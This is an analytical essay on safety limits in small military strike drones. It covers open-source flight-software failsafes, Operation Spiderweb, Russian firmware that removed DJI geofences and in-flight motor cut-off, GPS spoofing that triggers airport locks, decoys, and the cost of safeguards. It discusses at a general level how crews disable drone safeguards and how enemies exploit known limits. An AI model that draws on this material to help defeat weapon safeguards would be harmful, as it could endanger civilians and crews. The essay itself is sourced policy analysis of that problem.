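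The physical evidence is also incomplete. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Some drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Investigators will often learn most from drones like these, which may not be typical of the ones that worked.

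Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, reports that a Geran-4 jet drone shot down in August 2026 contained American and European parts made only months earlier. Such manufacturing dates help investigators trace suppliers and work out the earliest date a factory could have finished the drone. Investigators can learn little from them about the drone's software, which a technician may have replaced the night before launch.

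### Secrecy and evidence

An army has good reasons to keep its logs from the enemy. By default, PX4 starts recording when the pilot arms the motors, so the first position in the log is usually the launch site, where the crew may still be working. The settings can reveal radio methods, and the loaded limits show where the drones are allowed to attack.

Encryption protects those details. PX4's *Log Encryption* describes a method in which the drone creates a new key to encrypt each log, then encrypts that key with a public key. The matching private key stays at base, so someone who finds only the memory card cannot read the file. The feature is off by default, requires custom firmware and uses a lot of memory on boards that are often nearly full. A log meant as evidence also needs a signature to show who wrote it, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a fake log.

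But encryption also prevents the victims' investigators from reading a weapon's files. Ukraine could read the target code from Zaporizhzhia only because Russia had left it unencrypted. If Russia encrypts the next version, outsiders will have to rely on the Russian army to give them access to the files, which it has little reason to do.

An army could reduce this conflict by publishing hashes of the records while keeping the records secret. It would add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents. A 100 km square holds only 100 million positions at 10 m spacing, and a computer could try them all within a minute. The army would then build a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, and those results in pairs again, until a single 32-byte number remained. For 4,096 flights in a day, 12 further hashes, or 384 bytes, are enough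 to prove that one flight's record was among them.

After a disputed strike, the army could show that flight's record to an investigator it trusts, who would check it against the published number without seeing the other flights. If the launch position had its own random number and its own place in the tree, the army could withhold the position and still prove the rest of the record. The army could not rewrite the record after learning whom the drone had hit, but it could still refuse to show it, record false data from the start or launch drones that it never registered.

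## Safety functions in open-source flight software and what units do with them

The soldiers who fly a drone can also change its limits, often without asking anyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, by a Swedish master sergeant, reports that an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides in Ukraine run open-source software such as Betaflight. Anyone who can program may rewrite it. These programs contain many safety functions, but their developers designed them for civilian flying, with working satellite signals and no explosives on board.

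### What the programs do by default

In flight software, "arming" means allowing the motors to spin and is unrelated to the warhead. ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* lists more than a hundred reasons the program may block arming, including two satellite receivers whose positions differ by 50 m or more, a weak battery, and a record of an earlier processor crash. Betaflight blocks arming if it has no radio signal, the throttle is up or the drone is not level, according to SpeedyBee's *What to do When a drone can't be armed*. PX4 blocks arming on a low battery but by default allows it without a satellite fix. PX4 can also require permission from an external system before the motors start. This function is off by default, but it would be a natural place to connect a separate safety board.

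The programs differ most in how they respond to a lost radio link. An ArduPilot multicopter typically flies back to its launch point, or lands if it has no usable satellite position. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* explains that it continues to do so even if the link recovers, until the pilot switches modes. PX4 usually hovers or circles for a few seconds to let the user react, then returns, lands or stops the motors, depending on its settings. Betaflight normally waits 1.5 seconds, then cuts the motors so the drone drops. Liang's *What's Failsafe and How to Setup on FPV Drone* lists a controlled landing and a flight home as alternatives.

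The flight home needs a satellite receiver. The drone climbs, turns towards home, flies back, descends and stops its motors when it senses the ground. Betaflight's *GPS Rescue* warns that this can fail even if it is set up correctly. A drone without a compass may also fly 50 to 80 m the wrong way before it determines its heading.

For a low battery, ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests returning at the first threshold and landing at the second. PX4's recommended setting also compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return. If PX4 measures the battery itself and nobody has entered its capacity, this comparison never triggers a return and the pilot gets no warning.

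When an autonomous PX4 drone loses its position estimate, it tries to return, then to land, and finally just to descend. If two satellite receivers disagree, which can be a sign of spoofing, PX4 only issues a warning by default. PX4 also supports a motor cut-off switch. A flying drone falls as soon as the pilot uses it, and the pilot has five seconds to undo the cut-off.

The PX4 functions closest to hard limits, including maximum flight time and flight termination, are off by default. None of the standard failsafes amounts to runtime assurance. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* states that the failsafe will not detect malfunctioning flight software. These functions respond to problems such as lost signals and flat batteries, and a faulty update could cause a malfunction without triggering any of them.

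### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with FPV drones smuggled into Russia in wooden cabins on trucks. Ukraine says it hit more than 40 aircraft at four bases, and CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* gives the same figure. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack* cites open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged.

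The evidence that the drones ran ArduPilot is good. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) identifies Mission Planner, ArduPilot's ground-control program, in the SBU's footage. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), the software let drones continue along their paths after pilots lost the signal. Janes quotes a similar account from the SBU, which added that the warhead then activated automatically.

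Losing the link did not end the attack, although it would have sent many hobby drones home. The SBU may not have had to rewrite any code for this, because ArduPilot lets users set a drone to continue its planned mission when the link is lost.

This does not make the drones autonomous weapons. Lawfare found no evidence for claims that they were fully autonomous, and SBU sources told Kyiv Post that pilots controlled them in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Kyiv Post's sources say the SBU's own engineers built the drones, while CEPA identifies them as the Osa, made by a company called First Contact. Either way, the SBU spent about 18 months preparing the operation, so the response to a lost link was almost certainly decided higher up the chain of command.

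PX4 also has military users. Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones* reports that the Israeli army uses it and that it has turned up in Ukrainian drones. Auterion, PX4 founder Lorenz Meier's company, advertises its attack-drone software as proven in combat in Ukraine, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. On the Russian side, the best evidence concerns modified versions of Betaflight and the radio-link software used with it.

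### What the developers say about weapons

404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, commented on the Spiderweb footage, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." The project's code of conduct had already committed its developers not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems that use the software (ArduPilot, 2018). The project's guidelines for AI coding assistants repeat the ban.

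The pledge binds developers but not users. One participant in the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?* concedes that the team can do little except decline to support or advertise armed versions.

PX4's community has taken the opposite approach. In July 2026, engineers from 14 companies met to test a military version of MAVLink, the message format that links drones, payloads and ground stations. Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) describes payload control as the standard's most developed part. According to DroneXL (2026), Meier argues that the United States, Germany and Ukraine now buy attack drones much as people buy phones, and that the lasting value is in the software.

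ArduPilot's refusal means that the people who know its code best will not design a lost-link response for a drone with a warhead, so soldiers, workshops and companies have to design one themselves. PX4's developers could agree on a common response and test it properly, although the July event was about making different companies' equipment work together.

### When a civilian safeguard misfires

Most of the default responses are based on the assumptions that the launch point is safe and that whoever finds a landed drone is harmless, but neither assumption holds near a front line.

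| Protection | Purpose in civilian flying | What can happen on a strike drone |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start without a good position | Prevents a fly-away | Jamming keeps the drone on the ground |
| Return when the link fails | Saves the aircraft | A live warhead flies back to its crew and may lead the enemy to them |
| Land when the link or position fails | Avoids a crash | The enemy gets the drone, its software and its explosive |
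| Cut the motors when the link fails | Stops an uncontrolled flight | A short burst of jamming brings the drone down |
| Return while the battery can still cover the trip | Prevents a forced landing | The drone can reach only about half as far |
| Let the pilot stop the motors in flight | Protects people nearby | An enemy who forges the command can do the same |

Returning home can be dangerous because "home" is usually the place where the pilot last armed the motors, which on a strike mission is close to the crew. If the warhead has a live impact fuze, even a gentle landing there could set it off. This risk is inferred from how the function works, not from a reported accident.

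DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small camera drones, designed its drones to broadcast the pilot's position so that authorities with a DJI receiver called AeroScope can find people flying where they shouldn't. In Ukraine, Russian forces used AeroScope to aim artillery, and a Ukrainian drone expert confirmed to RFE/RL that they had killed people this way. According to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022), a spokesman for one Ukrainian unit said that the Russians could find its operators and begin targeting them within five or six minutes.

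In May 2022 Ukrainian crews began turning off the broadcast from their DJI drones, although DJI insisted that nobody could. They used a program that left the rest of the drone's software alone. An operations officer in the 68th Jager brigade had heard about the program from a friend in another unit. The decision is hard to fault, because the broadcast was getting pilots killed, and the careless hobbyists it protected aircraft from were a minor concern on a battlefield.

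### Modified DJI drones

The Ukrainian change affected one function. In the summer of 2023, a Russian volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, changed several with replacement firmware for the DJI Mavic 3. Shakirov reports in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that the firmware stopped the identifying broadcast, removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and allowed flight without satellite positioning. It also allowed larger batteries, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Users could not restore the original firmware after installing the replacement.

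The group shared the firmware informally but in a fairly organised way. It supplied laptops to service centres, more than 400 of them by August 2024, and soldiers' drones had to go there for the change because the group did not post the firmware for download. It apparently wanted to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, though versions occasionally leaked.

It claimed 90,000 modified drones by that August, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Outsiders cannot check these numbers, and DroneXL (2024) reports that the analyst Samuel Bendett doubted the 90,000 figure. Shakirov finds the numbers plausible because about 500 drones a day is only one or two per centre.

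In July 2025 attackers broke into the group's servers, put a false message on the laptops and shut the system down. The developers checked the firmware and found no changes from the week before the attack. If the attackers had quietly altered it, their version would have reached about 3,500 drones in a week at the claimed rate. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine had already disrupted other Russian software for converting DJI drones, as it announced in *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024). So a unit that replaces the maker's firmware with a volunteer's removes unwanted limits but becomes dependent on the volunteer's security.

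DJI itself removed its best-known limit in the United States. Until January 2025, its drones could not take off inside a restricted zone such as an airport, and they would slow down and hover at the edge of one, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. On 13 January, an update to DJI's apps replaced the block with a warning that the pilot could ignore. DJI said it had introduced the system in 2013, when there were few official rules for drones, and that responsibility ultimately lies with the operator. Mezha's *Drone maker DJI shuts down its system for restricting flights* (2025) notes that the change came days after a DJI drone damaged a firefighting plane over California.

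DJI's change is the clearest example of a geofence disappearing from a large fleet through a routine update. Pilots only had to install the new version, and no hacker was involved. DJI had defensible reasons for the change, which had nothing to do with weapons.

### Drones that no longer switch off

The only injuries in these accounts involve FPV drones. Ukrainian electronic-warfare operators had learned to stop a Russian drone's motors or flip it upside down by imitating its pilot's control signal. In 2024 a Russian group that began by collecting donations for the army responded with its own version of the radio-link software. This version made drones wait longer for a lost signal to return and removed the ability to stop their motors in the air.

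This also prevented the drone's own pilot from turning off the motors once they were armed, "leading to some injuries", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences article. The article does not give a number or describe the accidents, so it cannot be used to calculate an injury rate.

A hypothetical unit shows why soldiers might accept the risk. Suppose it launches 20 drones a day, and jamming interrupts the link on eight of them for longer than the default wait, so all eight fall. If a longer wait lets half of them recover, four more drones a day get through. Suppose the change also injures someone once in 2,000 launches, or every 100 days. The unit then gets 400 extra drones through for each injury, and many commanders would accept that trade-off. The unit would probably not count a civilian hurt by a drone that flew on without a pilot.

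Soldiers also influence what the developers build. The group updated its software monthly or even every two weeks, a pace close to DevDroid's, and knew which version worked best in which area. The author counts at least 25 builds, not including Ukrainian ones, of which about four received regular updates in 2025. The group says it has stopped work on the radio software, though units are probably still sharing it on Telegram. A related version of Betaflight, released in December 2025, reportedly warns the pilot when the drone receives a command to stop its motors, since such a command suggests a skilled jamming team nearby.

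Not all of these changes remove limits. Some builds include what the author calls "suicide" functions for lost drones. He does not explain how they work, but they are probably meant to keep the drone out of enemy hands.

### Explosives added by hand

Changes to the payload are the least organised. CSIS describes how an ordinary FPV drone becomes a strike drone when someone attaches an improvised explosive, or a bomber when they add a release mechanism. Design and workmanship can vary between workshops, and the flight software may have no information about the fuze. In that case, the software's checks before the motors start don't test whether the warhead is safe.

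There is much less public evidence about field changes to fuzes than about firmware. Janes reports that during Spiderweb, the strike on a fifth base, Ukrainka, failed because munitions exploded on the way there. The fuzes, the batteries or the handling may have been at fault. The explosion shows that improvised munitions are dangerous to move, but it doesn't show that anyone had disabled a safeguard.

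The degree of control varied widely across these cases. The SBU planned its drones' behaviour centrally and could have tested it. The Russian firmware groups had no formal authority, but they had version numbers, feedback and, in one case, a controlled distribution network. A soldier who tapes an explosive to a drone may have none of these. An investigator with a good software record could identify a volunteer group's build, but there might be no record of a hand-made fuze.

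### How long an editable limit lasts

A limit that the user can change lasts only as long as the user wants it. Crews in Ukraine have changed such settings to stay alive and to get more drones through jamming, and they will probably treat limits on autonomous attack the same way. A time limit might survive because the battery often runs out first. But crews will be annoyed the first time a geofence keeps the warhead unarmed because a tank is 50 m beyond the line, or a target list excludes the vans in which enemy soldiers travel.

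Locking the setting helps, but perhaps not for long. From about June 2022, DJI shipped drones on which users could not switch off the position broadcast. By the summer of 2023, the Russian volunteers had firmware that disabled it on the Mavic 3. Signed firmware on a separate safety board should be harder to defeat than the lock on a consumer drone. But the weapon's owner would be the one trying to defeat it, with physical access to the board, many identical boards to practise on and plenty of time.

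The crew's reasons for breaking a lock therefore matter as much as the lock. Many users will resent a limit that lands an armed drone whenever it meets jamming. They lose less with one that keeps the warhead unarmed and lets the drone fly on. How quickly a commander can approve a legitimate change also matters. Few crews will bother to tamper with the board if a new permitted area takes ten minutes to sign and load, but some probably will if it takes three days and the front has moved in the meantime.

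## How an adversary can use limits it has learned

An enemy may find out a drone's settings, even though it cannot change them as the drone's crew can. If it learns that the drone never attacks beyond a certain road, it can park its tanks on the far side. Scharre calls this exploitation of predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking".

As an argument against fixed limits, it has three premises. The enemy must learn the limit, it must be able to act on it in time, and its gain must outweigh the harm that the limit prevents. Suppose the enemy learns the limit with probability $d$ and can then respond in time with probability $r$, and each successful response costs the attacking army $G$. A limit that prevents harm worth $S$ per mission is a bad bargain only if

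$$d\,r\,G > S.$$

If $d$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.3, the enemy escapes in 15 percent of the missions that would otherwise have succeeded, or 150 in every 1,000. If the limit also prevents ten strikes on civilians in those 1,000 missions, somebody has to decide whether preventing them is worth letting 150 enemy vehicles escape. The army can attack many of those vehicles again the next day, but it cannot undo a strike on civilians.

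Most forms of exploitation make the weapon hold back, so its owner misses a target but nobody else is harmed. It is worse when the enemy makes the weapon dangerous, for example by shifting its measured position so that the geofence no longer protects a village.

### How an enemy learns a limit

An adversary can learn the limits most directly from captured drones, as the readable target list from Zaporizhzhia showed. Encryption would slow the adversary down, but a safety board has to read its limits in flight, so the key must be somewhere on the drone.

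An enemy can also learn limits by watching the drones. Timing a single drone that finds no target is enough to reveal a fixed 20-minute search limit. A geographic boundary takes longer to work out, because each drone that turns back reveals only one point on it.

Other limits are public from the start. The mine protocol gives the 30-day limit for scattered anti-personnel mines, and ArduPilot and PX4 publish their default responses to a lost signal.

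### The bombs that did not explode

An enemy can even benefit from a limit without knowing about it. When Argentine pilots attacked the British fleet off the Falkland Islands in 1982, their bombs had fuzes that armed only some time after release. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) explains that this delay protects the aircraft, because a bomb that explodes directly below a low-flying plane can bring it down.

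British defences pushed the pilots down to heights at which the delay was too long. In Argentina at War's *Argentine Naval Aviation* (2025), a naval pilot recalls warning air force colleagues that British radar could detect a high approach from 150 nautical miles away. Pilots flew the last 150 miles as low as 10 feet above the sea and released their bombs at 150 feet, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released in level flight from that height, about 46 m, reaches the sea after

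$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 46}{9.8}} \approx 3.1 \text{ s}.$$

A bomb's fuze has less time to arm if the aircraft is diving or the bomb hits the side of a ship, and it cannot arm if it needs longer than that. At least 13 bombs hit eight British ships without exploding on impact. One blew up later aboard HMS *Antelope* during an attempt to defuse it, and the ship sank. American officials also suspected defective fuzes at the time, so the arming delay may not explain all 13.

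These accounts contain no evidence that the British knew the fuze settings and planned around them. British radar and missiles would have forced the pilots to fly low anyway, below the release height the designers had assumed.

Argentina could have solved the problem without giving up the delay. Some bombs have tails that slow their fall, which gives the fuze time to arm and the aircraft time to get clear. The Argentine navy had them, but Naval Gazing notes that Argentine pilots did not always use them. A drone's arming distance could become outdated in the same way, without any change to the software, if new defences force crews to attack from closer in.

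### Waiting beyond the line, or until the time runs out

An enemy who knows a geofence well can shelter just inside it as well as outside, because the safety margin lies inside the boundary. In the earlier example of a 2 km square with a 200 m position error, the fuze arms at least 550 m inside the boundary and returns to safe before the drone has flown another 350 m. The drone normally could not hit anything within 200 m of the boundary, an area that makes up 36 percent of the square.

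An adversary can shelter in areas that a geofence puts off limits, which is most troubling where the geofence protects civilians. If no autonomous weapon may attack inside a village, the village becomes a more attractive place to hide a tank.

The closest reported case concerns a political boundary. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters (*Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026) that Ukraine deliberately flew drones near Russia's border with the Baltic states because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this.

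Whether a target can outlast a weapon's time limit depends on how quickly it can react. A Patriot, the American air-defence system that Ukraine uses, takes 25 minutes or more to set up or move, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group. The Russian S-400 reportedly needs about five minutes. A Patriot crew therefore cannot drive away during a 20-minute search, but it can switch off its radar at once.

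A radar that is switched off detects nothing. The Snake Island Institute reports that Ukrainian crews limit their transmissions or shut radars down because Russia hunts them, and that this widens the gaps in coverage. A Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, so ten launched one after another could keep a cautious enemy's radar off all day. The enemy would save the radar by exploiting the weapon's limit, but the attacker may be content with that because its aircraft could fly past.

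### Decoys and disguises

An enemy that learns a weapon's target-class whitelist knows which decoys are worth building. In 2022 Ukraine put out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and they drew at least 10 Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) gives estimates of $1 million to $6.5 million per missile, or $10 million to $65 million for 10. It says the decoys drew the missiles in a week, whereas Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* says a few weeks. Both accounts are based on the same Washington Post article, whose source was an anonymous Ukrainian official.

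Ukraine has since done the same with Patriots. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, a Modern War Institute article by two American officers, takes this as evidence that the decoys work. But Russian officials also have reasons to exaggerate.

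The officers say painted wood and broken parts are good enough because Russia's cheap reconnaissance drones send back low-resolution video, and its forces have already fired the missile by the time anyone spots the fake. Ukrainian crews also move the decoys and tend to them after a strike, as they would a real battery.

People chose the targets in these cases, so decoys are not a weakness specific to whitelists. An autonomous drone may be easier to fool because, unlike a person, it cannot question an odd detail such as a strange generator on a launcher. A monitor would not intervene either, since the decoy appears to belong to a listed class and is inside the permitted area.

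Whether decoys are worth their cost depends on the price of the weapons they attract. Suppose an enemy parks one real launcher among four copies that cost $5,000 each and replaces every copy that is hit. An attacker who cannot tell them apart needs five shots on average to hit the real one. That costs $5 million with missiles at $1 million each. With drones at $500 each, it costs $2,500, and the enemy loses $20,000 worth of copies as well as the launcher. The copies still delay the attacker, but cheap drones remove much of their financial advantage.

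Russia uses decoys against air defences too. Of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones it launched in December 2025, 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 percent were decoys, according to Anokhin's (2026) *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. AP's *Operation False Target* reports that some decoys carry cameras that help Russia locate the defences that react to them. An autonomous interceptor with "Shahed" on its target list would probably chase both strike drones and decoys.

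An adversary can also avoid autonomous attacks by making its forces look like a class that is not on the whitelist. It can hide a tank under a lorry's canopy or move its soldiers in vans. But a van has no armour, and the whitelist restricts only autonomous attacks. Artillery and piloted drones can still hit the van once a person has identified it, so the soldiers inside may face a greater danger than the one they avoided.

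### False positions

The clearest sign of someone deliberately exploiting a drone's limit comes from Russia and involves the lock that stops commercial drones, such as DJI's, from flying at airports. From 2016, satellite receivers on ships near the Russian coast showed the ships at airports on land.

*Above Us Only Stars* (2022), by the American security research group C4ADS, traced this through the positions that ships broadcast. It found 9,883 instances of false positions, affecting 1,311 ships, between February 2016 and November 2018. In Russia and Crimea, the false position was always a civilian airport, often dozens of kilometres away. C4ADS concludes that the transmitters were meant to trigger the airport lock, which would make a drone land or fly away. Short episodes in remote places coincided with visits by President Putin, which fits that explanation.

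All three premises seem to hold. The airport rule was public, a transmitter could be running before any drone arrived, and the operators lost little by disrupting passing ships. But the purpose is an inference. *New Report Details GNSS Spoofing Including Denial-of-Service Attacks*, in Inside GNSS, notes that C4ADS could not confirm that anyone was targeting specific receivers. The figures also count ships, so they don't measure how many drones the method stopped. Replacement firmware, such as the Russian volunteers' version for the Mavic 3, defeats the method by removing the lock, and crews whose drones keep landing unexpectedly have good reason to install it.

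Ukraine uses a system called Pokrova to send false positions to Russian drones on a large scale. On 2 October 2024, Russia lost 23 of the 105 drones it launched, or 22 percent, to electronic warfare. The share rose to 45 percent over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. Russia has since fitted 16-element antennas in place of eight-element ones to better resist jamming and false signals.

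Those attacks mislead the drone's navigation and do not rely on any safety limit. If a monitor stopped such a drone, its owner would lose little, because the drone was going to miss anyway. The loss is greater if the drone navigates by camera while its monitor depends on satellites, because the enemy can then stop a drone that would have hit its target.

False signals have apparently also carried drones across national borders. In May 2026 Ukrainian drones bound for Russian ports strayed into the Baltic states and Finland, and Ukraine blamed Russian interference. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that drones reached Rezekne in Latvia, nearly 50 km from the Russian border, and that the prime minister resigned in the crisis that followed. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, only a few of the hundreds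 of drones launched in that direction went astray. Still, a geofence along the Latvian border would not have stopped any drone whose safety kernel accepted the false position.

Checking a drone's satellite-derived position against its motion sensors or a camera catches crude attacks. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that a patient attacker can imitate ordinary drift and stay below the alarm threshold. But staying hidden also limits how far the attacker can move the drone, and *Drones in Distress* (2019) builds on this point. The boundary still holds if the kernel's margin covers the largest shift that could go undetected.

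*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) notes that a drone needs working GPS to fly home after an alarm, so an attack on GPS can both trigger this fallback and disable it. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, calculate an "escape time", during which the position error should stay tolerable, and have the drone leave the transmitter's range before it ends. This saves the drone, but the enemy has still driven it away from its target. With a constant sensor error of 0.01 m/s² and an allowed position error of 200 m, the escape time is 200 seconds, enough to fly 5 km at 25 m/s.

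### More limits, and more ways to trigger them

An enemy who wants to prevent an attack needs to trigger only one of a weapon's fixed limits. The common defence of such limits, that an enemy would have to defeat several at once, holds only when the enemy wants the weapon to do something forbidden. Suppose a weapon may attack only if its position, time and target checks all pass, and the checks fail independently. If an enemy can make each check wrongly pass in 10 percent of flights, all three wrongly pass in 0.1 percent. If it can make each check wrongly refuse in 10 percent of flights, it stops 27 percent of attacks.

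Adding limits therefore protects bystanders but causes more missions to fail. The checks also have to be independent of each other. C4ADS notes that cheap transmitters have given systems a false time as well as a false position, so if a safety board sets its clock by satellite, one false signal could defeat both its time limit and its location limit.

### Changing, hiding and randomising the values

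Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except its key. A weapon designer can similarly accept that the enemy knows a boundary and a timer exist, and change their values for every mission. A captured drone then reveals only the area set for its own mission. This works well for limits on place and time, which the crew loads before launch anyway, but badly for limits on target classes, because a tank looks the same on every mission.

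Civilians who know where and when autonomous weapons will be searching can stay away, and an army that keeps these boundaries secret denies them that chance. Neighbouring units also need this information.

Random values make observation less useful. Suppose each drone's search limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30 minutes. An enemy can learn that range by watching more flights, but not when the next drone will stop searching. An enemy that comes out of hiding after 20 minutes will find half the drones still searching, so it has to wait the full 30 to be safe. The attacker's own infantry must also wait 30 minutes unless someone tells them the actual value.

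Randomising a limit does not weaken the guarantee if every possible value is stricter than a fixed maximum. A kernel could pull all four sides of the 2 km square inwards by the same random distance of up to 300 m, and the drone would never be allowed outside the approved line. The drone would lose about 27 percent of the area on average.

The larger objection is that a limit the drone picks at random in flight makes it harder for its own user to control. Scharre argues that control over an autonomous system depends on predicting what it will do and being able to correct it when it goes wrong. The user cannot correct a drone beyond radio contact and so has to rely on prediction, which the random limit makes less reliable. The army can avoid most of this problem by drawing the value before launch. The crew then knows, for example, that the drone will stop searching after 17 minutes, and investigators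 can find that figure in the record, while the enemy knows only that the limit is between 10 and 30 minutes.

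## What safeguards cost on a drone worth a few hundred dollars

Armies buy small strike drones by the hundred thousand, so even a cheap safeguard can noticeably reduce how many they can afford. The size of the reduction depends on whether the money goes to a part in every drone or to design, testing and certification that engineers do once.

### Drones and parts at current prices

In *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production*, Koval (2026) reported in April that a Ukrainian FPV drone of the common 10-inch size costs 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, or about $230 to $800. One model, BlueBird Tech's Zhakh, costs about $360. Valerii Zarubin, the company's co-founder, told Koval that American equivalents cost about $5,000, partly because of higher profit margins, slow approvals and the avoidance of Chinese parts.

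The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys one-way attack drones in bulk. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) sets fixed prices of $4,500 for a long-range model, $3,500 for a short-range one and $3,250 for each munition. The larger LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000, according to DroneXL (2026).

Terminal guidance has become cheap. In September 2025 the Ukrainian maker Vyriy listed its 10-inch drone with a TFL-1 module at 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. DroneXL (2026) reports that the module alone cost around $70 in October 2025, while UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives $100. A night version with a thermal camera costs 48,000 hryvnias, or about $1,090, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. A drone that also searched for its own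 targets would probably need more computing power and better navigation, so it would cost more.

Safeguards need parts of their own, and their retail prices give a rough upper limit:

- **Extra processor.** A flight controller approved for US military use costs $58, according to *The Unusual Machines Approach to Low-Cost Drones and Drone Components* (2025). A bare microcontroller costs a few dollars, but somebody has to design a board around it.
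- **Satellite receiver.** The Drone Flight's *BZGNSS GPS Module BZ-121/181/251 Dual Protocol M10 Chip for FPV Drone* lists one at $37.
- **Safe-and-arm device.** This keeps the warhead from firing until set conditions are met. Flash Army's *MARIUPOL v2.3 Initiator* lists a Ukrainian unit with a safety pin, an arming delay, a disarm command and a self-destruct timer at 1,020 hryvnias, about $23. The Pentagon's $3,250 covers the warhead as well, so it does not show what an American safe-and-arm device costs.
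- **Secure storage.** A chip that protects cryptographic keys costs roughly a dollar in bulk, and a memory card for the flight record costs a few dollars.

### A $50 part on a $500 drone

If a drone costs $c$ and a safeguard adds $s$, a fixed budget buys fewer drones by the fraction

$$\frac{s}{c+s}.$$

Adding a $50 part to a $500 drone reduces the number that a $10 million budget can buy from 20,000 to about 18,180, or by 9 percent. On a fixed budget, the same part would reduce the number of drones an army could buy by 12 percent for a $360 drone, 4 percent for a $1,090 drone and 0.1 percent for a $35,000 drone.

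Commanders care more about hits than about airframes, so the useful measure is cost per hit. The most detailed public figures come from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), a former Slovak officer's account of six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. His team hit its target and detonated the warhead in 43 percent of sorties. At about $500 per sortie, each success cost about $1,163. If a safeguard added $50 to each drone, the success rate would have to rise to 47.3 percent to keep the cost per success unchanged.

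A better safe-and-arm device might lower the cost per success. In about 10 percent of the team's sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead did not explode. If a $50 device prevented half of those failures, the success rate would rise to 48 percent and each success would cost $1,146, slightly less than before. A geofence that wrongly refused one good attack in ten would raise the cost per success to about $1,292, even if the geofence itself were free. That is more than the $1,279 that would result from adding a $50 part that doesn't change the success rate.

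Armies already pay extra for parts that get drones through jamming. BlueBird Tech's *Bomber drones for defense units* lists the fibre-optic Zhakh at 48,800 hryvnias, three times the price of the radio version. The TFL-1's maker claims that its module makes strikes two to four times as effective for about 10 percent more money. At $70, though, the module would add closer to 19 percent to the price of the rest of Vyriy's drone.

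Ukrainian units also earn points they can spend on equipment for each confirmed hit, and a hit with the guidance module earns an extra point worth about 10,000 hryvnias, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. None of these sources mentions a reward for avoiding a wrong strike. In the US, the Marine Corps capped the price of its FPV drones at $4,000 and made cost the "primary weighted measure", DroneLife (2026) reports. A maker therefore has little reason to add a limit that prevents harm without raising the hit rate, unless the army requires it.

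### Spreading the cost of certification

One-time work behaves differently. If certification costs $F$ and covers $N$ drones, the total added cost per drone is

$$s + \frac{F}{N}.$$

Suppose certifying a safety kernel costs $1 million. Nobody has published a real figure for one on a cheap drone.

| Drones sharing the certification | Cost per drone |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $500 |
| 4,000, the smallest order in the second phase of Drone Dominance | $250 |
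| 60,000, all the orders projected for that phase | $17 |
| 500,000 | $2 |
| 8 million, roughly Ukraine's yearly capacity for FPV drones | $0.13 |

The capacity figure comes from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), which also reports that more than 160 companies make these drones. If 160 companies each certified their own kernel, they would spend $160 million in total, an average of $20 per drone at full capacity. Small makers would pay far more per drone than the average. Sharing one kernel would save nearly all of that money, although each maker would still have to measure how its own airframe turns and brakes.

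Frequent updates make the difference much larger. A kernel that the updates cannot change needs certifying only once, but an army that recertified the whole weapon every three weeks would pay the $1 million about 17 times a year. That comes to $34 a drone each year for a fleet of 500,000 and $8,500 for a fleet of 2,000.

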